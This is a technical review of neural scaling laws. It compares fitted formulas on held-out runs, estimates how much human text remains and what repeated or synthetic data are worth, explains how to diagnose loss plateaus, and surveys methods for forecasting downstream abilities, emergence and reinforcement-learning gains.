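To test how far ahead the law can predict, the researchers trained small networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The network sees 40 binary digits and must say whether an odd or even number of them are 1, counting only four digits whose positions it doesn't know. Its loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, then drops. The unified law predicted the drop accurately from a limited set of points. But in a noise-free simulation, it succeeded only if the region spanned by the fitted points came close enough to each fold. Adding more resources to the formula therefore lets a researcher approach a break from more directions, but they still need data near the break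 to predict it.

### Errors on runs kept out of the fit

The fairest comparison of formulas is to fit them all to the smaller runs and score them on larger ones. Caballero and colleagues did this for models of fixed size trained on increasing amounts of data. Averaging their results for five language models and five translation models gives the following errors. (They measured errors in logarithms, which for small values are close to percentages.)

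| Formula | Error, language-model loss | Error, translation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 1.4% | 22% |
| Power law and floor | 0.10% | 3.4% |
| Power law and floor, with an extra constant for a gradual transition | 0.23% | 4.7% |
| Guessing level, power law and floor | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| Broken power law | 0.07% | 1.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a floor, which cuts the error on language models by a factor of 14. The broken law reduces the error only slightly further, and for the smallest language model it does worse than the plain power law with a floor. Its advantage is clearer in translation. Across all the language tests, which include task scores as well as losses, the broken law is the best formula in 75% of cases.

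These networks had a fixed size, so the constant in each fit is largely a capacity plateau, not the entropy of text.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training together, which is closer to what a forecaster of large models needs. Hoffmann's team supplied the original Chinchilla data. The table's middle column is a simpler version of the unified law, with breaks, bottleneck terms and a floor but no opposing terms or upper limits.

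| Training runs | Chinchilla formula | Simpler version | Unified law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Transformers, constant learning rate | 7.2% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Recurrent networks, constant learning rate | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The Chinchilla formula is the least accurate in every row, even on the runs it was invented to describe. Its 1.7% error matters because, with the refitted constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by that much would take about four times the compute. The error is also more than ten times that of the power law with a floor in the earlier table, although the two tests used different models and their held-out runs may not have been equally far from the fitted runs.

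A fit with low error on held-out runs may also predict poorly for a different family of models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that when broken power laws were used to predict task accuracy, their errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families as on new runs of familiar ones.

In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *RoboJEPA* (2026), took the method to robotics. Their models, developed at Meta, predict what a robot's cameras will show after an action. The prediction is not an image but a set of numbers that a separate, fixed network uses to describe the image. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the error to

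L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln A + α ln C − γ (ln C)²

This is a parabola instead of a straight line, with a slope of α − 2γ ln C that changes steadily as compute grows. If γ is positive, progress speeds up until the model nears the floor. If γ is negative, progress slows, and the formula predicts that more compute will eventually make the model worse. Zholus and colleagues report that the law predicted model quality well beyond the scale at which they fitted it, on recordings from both real and simulated robots.

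Their result shows that a curve with a changing slope can be predictable over the range they tested, but the changing slope makes the floor harder to estimate. With a fixed exponent, any bend in the reducible loss is evidence about E. Here a bend can come from either E or γ, so two fits could give the same loss for every run but different values of E and γ. The floor also depends on the fixed network that describes the images, since that network determines what the models have to predict. Predictable scaling depends on that network too. When Zholus and colleagues used an earlier version of it, V-JEPA 2, their models did not scale predictably.

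## Flattening caused by scarce data, repeated data or hard optimization

A constant in a fitted formula shows that a curve flattens, but not why. Curves often flatten because one input has stopped growing while the others continue to grow. For language models, that input may soon be human-written text. A developer who runs short can train on the same text again, generate artificial text or continue training an older model, but each of these has limits. A curve can also flatten when data and parameters are plentiful, if the optimizer doesn't train the bigger network well.

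### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They count only text good enough for training, and they raised the figure by a factor of two to five because developers can use the same text more than once. Multiplying 300 trillion by the number of training passes would therefore count repetition twice.

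They estimate with 80% confidence that language models will exhaust the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They revised this partly because carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, which made their estimate of the usable stock about five times larger.

The date when the text runs out depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter. Many developers "overtrain", using well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3-70B was overtrained by a factor of 10. In the 2024 projections, overtraining by a factor of 5 uses up the stock of text by 2027, and a factor of 100 uses it up by 2025. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* puts overtraining in frontier models at up to a factor of 100. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough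 for a model with 15 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, but only 150 billion parameters at 2,000, so the text runs out with a hundredth of the compute.

According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, web data grow roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, so new writing won't keep up with compute. The shortage is worse in languages other than English. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets. Companies are also looking for text offline. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are bulk-buying used books"), from July 2026, describes single orders of 1,000 to 1 million books.

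Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with the stock of data fixed, bigger models could still bring gains worth up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before a plateau. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that a model with 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion training tokens would have a loss about 0.023 nats above the floor. Unlimited parameters would remove slightly more than half of this, leaving 0.011 due to limited data. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates to 600 times more tokens than the largest run in the fit. But 0.011 is smaller than the standard error of the floor itself, 0.03, so nobody could distinguish a plateau caused by limited data from the floor using the fitted constant alone.

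### What a repeated token is worth

The standard formula for repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They replace the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number of effective tokens:

D′ = U + U·r\*·(1 − e^(−r/r\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and r\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. The same form applies to parameters beyond the best number for the unique data. The fit gives r\* ≈ 15, which produces the following values.

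| Passes | Effective tokens, as a multiple of U | Value of one more pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 36% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 7% |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 0 |

Repetition can therefore never be worth more than 16 times the unique text. Muennighoff and colleagues based this limit on more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion tokens. They found meaningful gains up to about 16 passes, after which the gains shrank rapidly.

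Under this formula, extra passes over the data can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. In experimental runs with 44 passes, however, the loss rose partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss. Muennighoff and colleagues left this effect out of the formula because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the damage directly by comparing each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss closely followed

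ΔL = 0.0203·z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1)·N/U

N is the number of parameters, and the loss is in bits per byte of text. Suppose a model sees 20 tokens per parameter in total. If it makes four passes over its data, U is 5N, z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.012. If it makes 16 passes, U is 1.25N, z is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.29, or 25 times as much.

Both studies find that a few passes over the same data do little harm, but they disagree about the effect of many passes. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones after about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong measured that point at about five passes with 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten with 300. Weight decay makes repetition less harmful, and Chai and Xiong didn't use it, which may explain part of the gap. Most of their models were also small.

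In one set of experiments, models of different sizes trained repeatedly on the same billion unique tokens. Loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after fewer than four for a model with 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes on web text stayed near four. A developer who finds that a small model tolerates 15 passes can therefore expect the same of a large one only if the amount of unique text grows in proportion to the model.

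Even with a fixed amount of unique text, the height of the plateau depends partly on how the developer uses that text. Repeating each piece several times in a row, instead of going through the whole collection each time, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Going from 4 to 16 passes raised the loss by 0.218, but by only 0.054 when the text was split into different tokens on each pass.

### A formula in which bigger models can do worse

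Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, let the loss rise by adding a term for overfitting. They also separate D, the number of unique examples, from T, the number of examples the model sees, including repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

E is the lowest loss the model can approach, and L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses. The first two terms of h account for too few parameters and too little training. The third term accounts for overfitting, and it grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data. When h is small, the loss is close to E + (L₀ − E)h, which resembles the Chinchilla formula. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀.

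Suppose a developer has a fixed data set and unlimited compute. The second term vanishes, and as the model grows, the first term falls while the third rises. The loss therefore reaches a minimum above E and then increases. The best model size and the reducible loss at that size follow from the same algebra as for Baidu's fixed-size networks:

N ∝ D^(δ/(α+γ))

L − E ∝ D^(−αδ/(α+γ))

With the exponents in one of Bryant and Liu's illustrations (α = 0.34, γ = 0.5, δ = 1), ten times as much unique data cuts this apparent floor's height above E by about 60%. Adding only parameters or passes would never show that the true floor is lower.

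More passes do not raise the loss in this formula, because L is the lowest validation loss during a run. That is compatible with Chai and Xiong's results, which are losses at the end of training. Stopping a run when its validation loss is lowest avoids part of the damage from extra passes.

Bryant and Liu tested the formula on four experiments of their own and five published sets of language-model runs. For each, they predicted either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests, and the best competitor's error was usually about 1.5 times as large. The table gives the errors, again measured in logarithms, for some of the high-compute tests.

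| Training runs | Chinchilla formula | Muennighoff formula | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, one pass | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Muennighoff's runs, repeated text | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 15.6% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Small transformers, TinyStories | 16.7% | 7.9% | 18.3% |

The formula helps, but its 6% error on repeated text is still large for curves this shallow. It does worse than both older formulas on TinyStories. Bryant and Liu did not compare it with the unified law of Caballero and colleagues, which also allows for overfitting.

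### Whether models can write the missing text

Synthetic data are training examples that a model generates. The best-known evidence against relying on them is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) summarizes. When they trained each new model on the output of earlier ones, rare cases disappeared and the output drifted towards the average. Sampling can cause rare cases to disappear. For example, if an expression makes up one in 10,000 items, a sample of 10,000 items has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that learns only from that sample can't pass the expression on to the next one.

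This applies to indiscriminate use of generated text, and a developer can instead filter it or mix it with human writing. But generated text is becoming difficult to avoid completely. The same article cites the Pew Research Center, which found in August 2026 that AI had apparently helped to write over a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT came out. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that synthetic text also lacks the variety of human language and cannot solve the shortage by itself. The translation experiments of Bansal and colleagues are consistent with this, since machine-written training sentences lowered the scaling exponent.

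Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Answers in these fields are easier to check, so developers can discard wrong ones. This checking adds information that the model generating the data did not have.

Synthetic text might also help a model learn more from the text it already has. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) proposes finding pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and training a model to write the second from the first. The model then writes new related documents for the whole collection. These are meant to capture connections between documents that ordinary pretraining misses.

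*Pretraining progress is mostly data* says that leading developers use synthetic data widely, but it does not test whether such data can expand a collection without harming the model. It proposes comparing a model trained for many passes on a small, high-quality collection with one trained on synthetic text made from that collection. If the model trained on synthetic text keeps improving after repetition has stopped helping the other, the synthetic text has removed at least part of the data bottleneck.

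Better selection of existing text has helped a great deal. In the essay's small experiments, improvements in public data sets between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for improvements in models. But the stock of text is finite, and a developer who filters it aggressively has to repeat what is left more often.

### Reusing a model that has trained for too long

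Developers often continue training an existing model instead of starting again. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the benefit of the second stage shrinks as the first gets longer. If the first stage uses D₁ tokens and the second D₂, then

L = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

More first-stage training lowers the loss at which the second stage starts, through D₁^(−α₁), but it also makes the second stage's slope shallower. With the invented values α₂ = 0.40 and α₃ = 0.01, a first stage of 10 billion tokens gives the second stage an exponent of 0.170, so halving its reducible loss takes about 59 times as much second-stage data. After a first stage of 1 trillion tokens, the exponent is 0.124 and halving takes about 270 times as much.

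They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, in more than 450 runs. In the second stage, they trained some models further on code or mathematics. They enlarged others, for example by stacking a copy of the model's layers on top, and continued training them on the original text. Including the term with α₃ reduced the formula's prediction error from 0.0021 to 0.0016 for code, and from 0.0078 to 0.0028 for stacking. In one comparison, a model stacked from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters at first did better than a new 1-billion-parameter model, but the new model overtook it as the second stage grew longer.

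This seems to conflict with the finding of Chen, Vegesna and colleagues that growing a network partway through training improves its scaling exponent. Timing may explain the difference, since the problem Liew and Kato describe gets worse the longer the small model trains before it grows.

Liew and Kato suspect that an overtrained network sits in a steep part of the space of possible parameters, where further training is difficult. Their overtrained models had larger gradients in the second stage, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

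They also name two limits of their law. If D₁ exceeds e^(α₂/α₃), the second-stage exponent changes sign and more training would increase the loss. With their fitted values, this requires more than about 10¹⁷ tokens, and they expect the law to fail well before then. The law also implies that the curves for different values of D₁ all cross at D₂ = e^(α₁/α₃), after which a less trained starting model is better. They looked for this crossing with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs was too large to show whether it occurs.

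Fine-tuning is a shorter final stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Liew and Kato cite 2025 work by Springer and colleagues, who found that very long pretraining can also make models harder to fine-tune. A developer whose old model gains little from new data should therefore train a fresh model on the same data before concluding that the data are of little use.

### When optimization may be the limit

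*Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, a 2026 physics paper, gives an unusually clear case of error levelling off above its lowest possible value. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues trained transformers to describe the lowest-energy state of a grid of interacting quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets. They measured accuracy with the V-score, which is zero for the exact state and higher for worse approximations. The lowest possible score is known to be zero because the task has no noisy text or wrong labels.

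For networks with two to eight layers, the V-score fell as a power of compute. The exponent ranged from 1.29 for the easiest of four physical systems to 0.40 for the hardest. Rende and colleagues tested networks of up to 20 layers on one of these systems, and the gains levelled off beyond 12 layers.

They considered three explanations: a limit of the architecture, too few random samples of spin arrangements at each training step, and an optimizer that failed to find good parameters. Raising the number of samples from 16,384 to 20,480 did not remove the plateau, so they concluded that the main cause was probably the optimizer rather than sampling. This was a weak test, because random error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 25% more samples would reduce it by only about 11%. They also did not report trying another optimizer on the deep networks, which would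 have tested their preferred explanation directly.

The power law predicts that an ordinary network would need about 40 layers to match the best score of a network with the grid's symmetries built in. That forecast fails because of the plateau, as the law stops holding beyond 12 layers. Rende and colleagues therefore recommend building in the symmetries instead.

### Telling a bottleneck from a floor

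Researchers can often find the cause of a plateau by changing one resource at a time and checking whether the curve resumes its fall:

1. List everything that stayed fixed along the curve, including the number of parameters, the amount and source of unique data, the optimizer and the starting model.
2. Repeat the last few runs with different random seeds, to learn how small a change in loss is detectable.
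3. Increase one resource by a large factor, ideally ten. Retune the learning rate and batch size, because the best settings may have changed.
4. Compare the result with the fall that a fitted formula predicts for a bottleneck in that resource. If the loss falls by about that much, the plateau was a bottleneck.
5. If the loss does not change, restore that resource and try the next. If more parameters make the loss worse, suspect overfitting and add unique data.
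6. If no single change helps, change several resources together, then try a different optimizer and architecture. Only a plateau that survives all of this is a plausible floor.

The size of the change matters. Suppose a model's loss of 1.905 consists of a floor of 1.80, 0.10 from limited data and 0.005 from limited parameters, and that both reducible parts have an exponent of 0.35.

| Change | New loss | Fall |
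|---|---|---|
| 25% more unique data | 1.898 | 0.007 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.902 | 0.003 |
| Ten times the unique data | 1.850 | 0.055 |

If runs with different seeds vary by 0.01, only the last change has a visible effect. A researcher who tried only the first two would probably conclude that the model had reached its floor. The source of the data can matter as much as the amount, as it did for the *OWLS* speech models, which improved again only when recordings from a new source were added.

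A developer who already uses most of the available text can't get ten times more, but can test the effect of cutting the unique data to a tenth. In the same example, this would raise the loss by about 0.12, which is easier to detect than the fall from adding data. If the loss hardly changed, the amount of unique data would not be what limits the model. If it rose as predicted, more text would probably help, unless the curve flattens beyond the amount the developer has.

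## From lower loss to what a model can do

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, a developer would not know what a model will be able to do. To predict whether a much larger model will write working programs, the developer has to estimate its loss from compute, and then its score on a programming test from that loss. Each step adds error, and the second is usually harder.

### Two steps and their errors

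The first step uses the fitted laws for loss. For the second, developers often measure the loss on the test's own right answers and fit an S-shaped curve to the scores. The form in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) amounts to

score = c + a / (1 + e^(b(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss on the test, c is the score from guessing, c + a is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and b sets the steepness.

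An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score most where this curve is steep. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%. With b = 10 and L₀ = 1.0, a developer who predicts a loss of 1.00 when the true loss is 1.05 will predict a score of 62.5%, which is 9 points too high. At a predicted loss of 1.50, the same error changes the score by only 0.2 points.

The second step goes wrong when all the small models are on the flat part of the curve. The table compares two curves that differ only in L₀.

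| Loss on the test | Score if L₀ = 1.0 | Score if L₀ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 1.4 | 26.3% | 25.2% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 33.9% |
| 0.8 | 91.1% | 62.5% |

Suppose the developer has trained only models with losses of 1.4 and above. In that range, the two curves differ by about 1 point, less than the 1.4-point standard error of a 1,000-question test. At a loss of 1.0, they differ by 29 points.

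*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that teaching a model to follow instructions after pretraining can also change its scores substantially, without any change in pretraining compute.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early success. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training set. It used no results from the run itself. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very close.

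OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. The law was

−mean(ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

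The six groups left out the 15 hardest problems. The method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. It therefore excludes problems that small models always fail, where a sudden gain would be most surprising.

People also usually quote the share of problems solved rather than the mean logarithm of the pass rate, and two models with the same mean logarithm can solve different shares. A model with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two problems solves 50% of them on average, while a model with a pass rate of 0.3 on both solves 30%.

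Extrapolating from earlier models can also get the direction of change wrong. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models trained with less than about 10²³. The fivefold difference suggests that compute alone does not set the threshold.

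The Word in Context test shows the risk of explaining a model's failure too quickly. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance when given a single worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance without the architectural changes they had suggested.

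*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a case in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The last two models differ in size by a factor of 13, and there are no scores for sizes in between, so the results don't show whether the rise from 8% to 80% was sudden.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute apparent jumps in ability to the scoring rule. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets an entire answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. The table shows how pⁿ changes as p improves smoothly.

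| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens in 20, on average | 5-token answer exactly right | 20-token answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 90% | 67% |

The model's score on long answers rises by 55 points as p goes from 0.90 to 0.98, even though nothing abrupt happens to the model in that range. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. At p = 0.60, the model gets a 20-token answer right about once in 27,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

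Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account in several ways. When they scored GPT-3 models' answers to two arithmetic tasks by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also deliberately produced an apparent emergent ability in networks that reconstruct small photographs by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

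This explanation is convincing for many of the published jumps, but critics have several replies. Wei and colleagues had already considered exact match in 2022 and pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. They added that the scoring rule does not explain why the quality of intermediate steps rises above chance. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a word-unscrambling task in which the number of wrong tokens falls steadily at first and then levels off. This number tracks exact match poorly, so forecasting it would not help much to predict exact match.

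Multiple-choice tests have a related problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models put on wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but not if one of them has 0.40. Forecasting the right option's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

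A smooth measure can also improve for a long time before the model becomes useful. On a four-option test, raising the right option's probability from 0.05 to 0.20 is progress, but 0.20 is still below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that a measure needs a baseline for what counts as mastering the task.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even while the scores were flat, but they could not use it to predict when the scores would rise. This is still difficult in practice because the same arithmetic that creates the jump also magnifies forecast errors. If a developer predicts p = 0.98 and the model reaches 0.97, the score on 20-token answers is 54% instead of 67%.

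### How often task scores are predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether each task's score had a straight-line relationship with the loss after a transformation, such as taking the loss's exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. On each of the other 28, the score got worse with scale, rose and fell, was noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

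This count depends on the definition of "predictable". Lourie and colleagues class S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, though a forecaster with enough models on the rising part of the curve could fit it. Some results also looked irregular because of the experiments themselves. BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, showed no trend in a second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

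Their comparison of models pretrained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, is harder to dismiss. On a common-sense test called HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the models pretrained on C4 looked much better when they measured loss on program code. On a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. The curve from loss to ability therefore depends on the text used to measure loss as well as on the task.

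Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion. These researchers at Apple skip the loss entirely and predict the score Q from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the score Q is first rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. The formula gives an S-shaped curve with no break. With α = 0.2 and a starting score of 10%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 23%, 40%, 56% and 69%.

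Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted their scaling law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the results of larger runs on twelve tests. The paper gives the average error as 1.5 points in one summary and 2.0 in another, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 points for two-step methods. On one science test, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than a broken power law did but predicted the larger ones poorly. The researchers attribute this to the second step amplifying errors from the first.

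This is good evidence that the two-step method needlessly loses accuracy, but it does not overturn the 39%. The largest model used only 6.7 times as much compute as the fitted runs. The researchers also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, so they did not attempt the forecasts that emergence makes difficult. The results also depend on the training text, since models trained only on C4 did no better than guessing on mathematics and code.

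Poor tuning may explain part of the unreliability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each model size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was rough, and with 256 it was accurate. To get from loss to ability, they rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal abilities if their pretraining data are the same, but may not if the data differ. A developer can use this finding to decide which of two designs is better, but not to predict what score a given loss will bring.

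### Forecasting from models that score near zero

The best recent methods use more information than losses and scores. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on records of 144 training runs to predict a model's future test scores from its scores so far and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens. From the first 20% of a run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks in the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 points. A conventional S-curve had an error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network's uncertainty ranges, meant to contain 80% of the results, contained 78%. But the network needs data from the early part of a run, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start one.

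van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, went after the harder problem of small models that score almost nothing. Their solution, published in November, is to help the small models by a measured amount. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third brings in a stronger model that has seen the solution, and adds its preferences for the next token, multiplied by a hint level H, to those of the model under test.

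Scores rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored close to zero without hints. The researchers then fitted one S-curve to all the results, with a floor and a ceiling, in which the score depends on

β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

Hints and compute trade off at a fixed rate in this formula. If, hypothetically, half a unit of hint raised the score as much as ten times the compute, a small model's score at H = 0.5 would forecast the no-hint score of a model with ten times the compute. Setting H = 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

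On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%, and the curve predicted this to within 3 points. A standard curve's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with 10²² operations. Across several model families and three sets of problems, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

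| Method | What it uses | How far it predicts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step curve, in the Apple tests | Smaller models' losses and scores | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
| Direct law, in the same tests | Smaller models' scores | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
| Neural network of Hu and colleagues | First 20% of the same run | The rest of the run | 2.0 points |
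| Hinted curve | Smaller models' scores with and without hints | Over 1,000 times the compute in the longest cases | 4.3 points |

The tasks differ, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. The hinted forecasts cover by far the greatest distance, and from a much worse starting point. They also depend on careful experiments. For the method with a stronger model, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained most of the small models several times with different random seeds, and 10.2 points when they trained each model once.

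The method needs worked solutions, which developers may not have for the abilities that worry them most. The main comparisons also leave out cases in which no model in a family scored above zero, so they are weak evidence about false alarms, where the curve predicts an ability that does not appear.

### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes answers, a checker marks them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Pretraining laws do not cover this stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how far it can be predicted. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and they tracked its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held out. They fitted

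R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 65%, C_mid is 3,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.7. The pass rate is then 30% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 60% after 10,000 and 65% after 100,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, and the second adds less than 5.

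Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, leaving out the unsettled first 1,500, and predicted the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The same was true for a larger model, where they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000.

The choice of formula strongly affected the estimated ceiling, as it does the estimated floor of a loss curve. A power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same part of the longest run, put the ceiling at 100%, or at 74% when the fit began at 5,000 GPU-hours instead. The S-curve gave 64.5% from both starting points, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%.

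However, doubling the compute is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's for GPT-4, and once a curve is close to its ceiling, even a forecast of no change will be fairly accurate. The method also works only when training is stable. The initial recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours because answers had grown too long and the recipe cut off too many of them.

The researchers changed one part of the training recipe at a time to see which changes improved the best performance the model could reach and which only helped it get there sooner.

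| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% | |
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | |
| Longer answers during training, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of its RL compute |
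| Writing new answers continuously while training goes on | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the rewards | About the same | About the same |

Some of these effects depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost every version had the same ceiling, within the 2-point margin of error, and the versions differed mostly in speed. Even the more precise arithmetic, which had added 9 points to the early recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. This is probably because several of the changes fix the same instability, so any one of them can be dropped if the others are in place.

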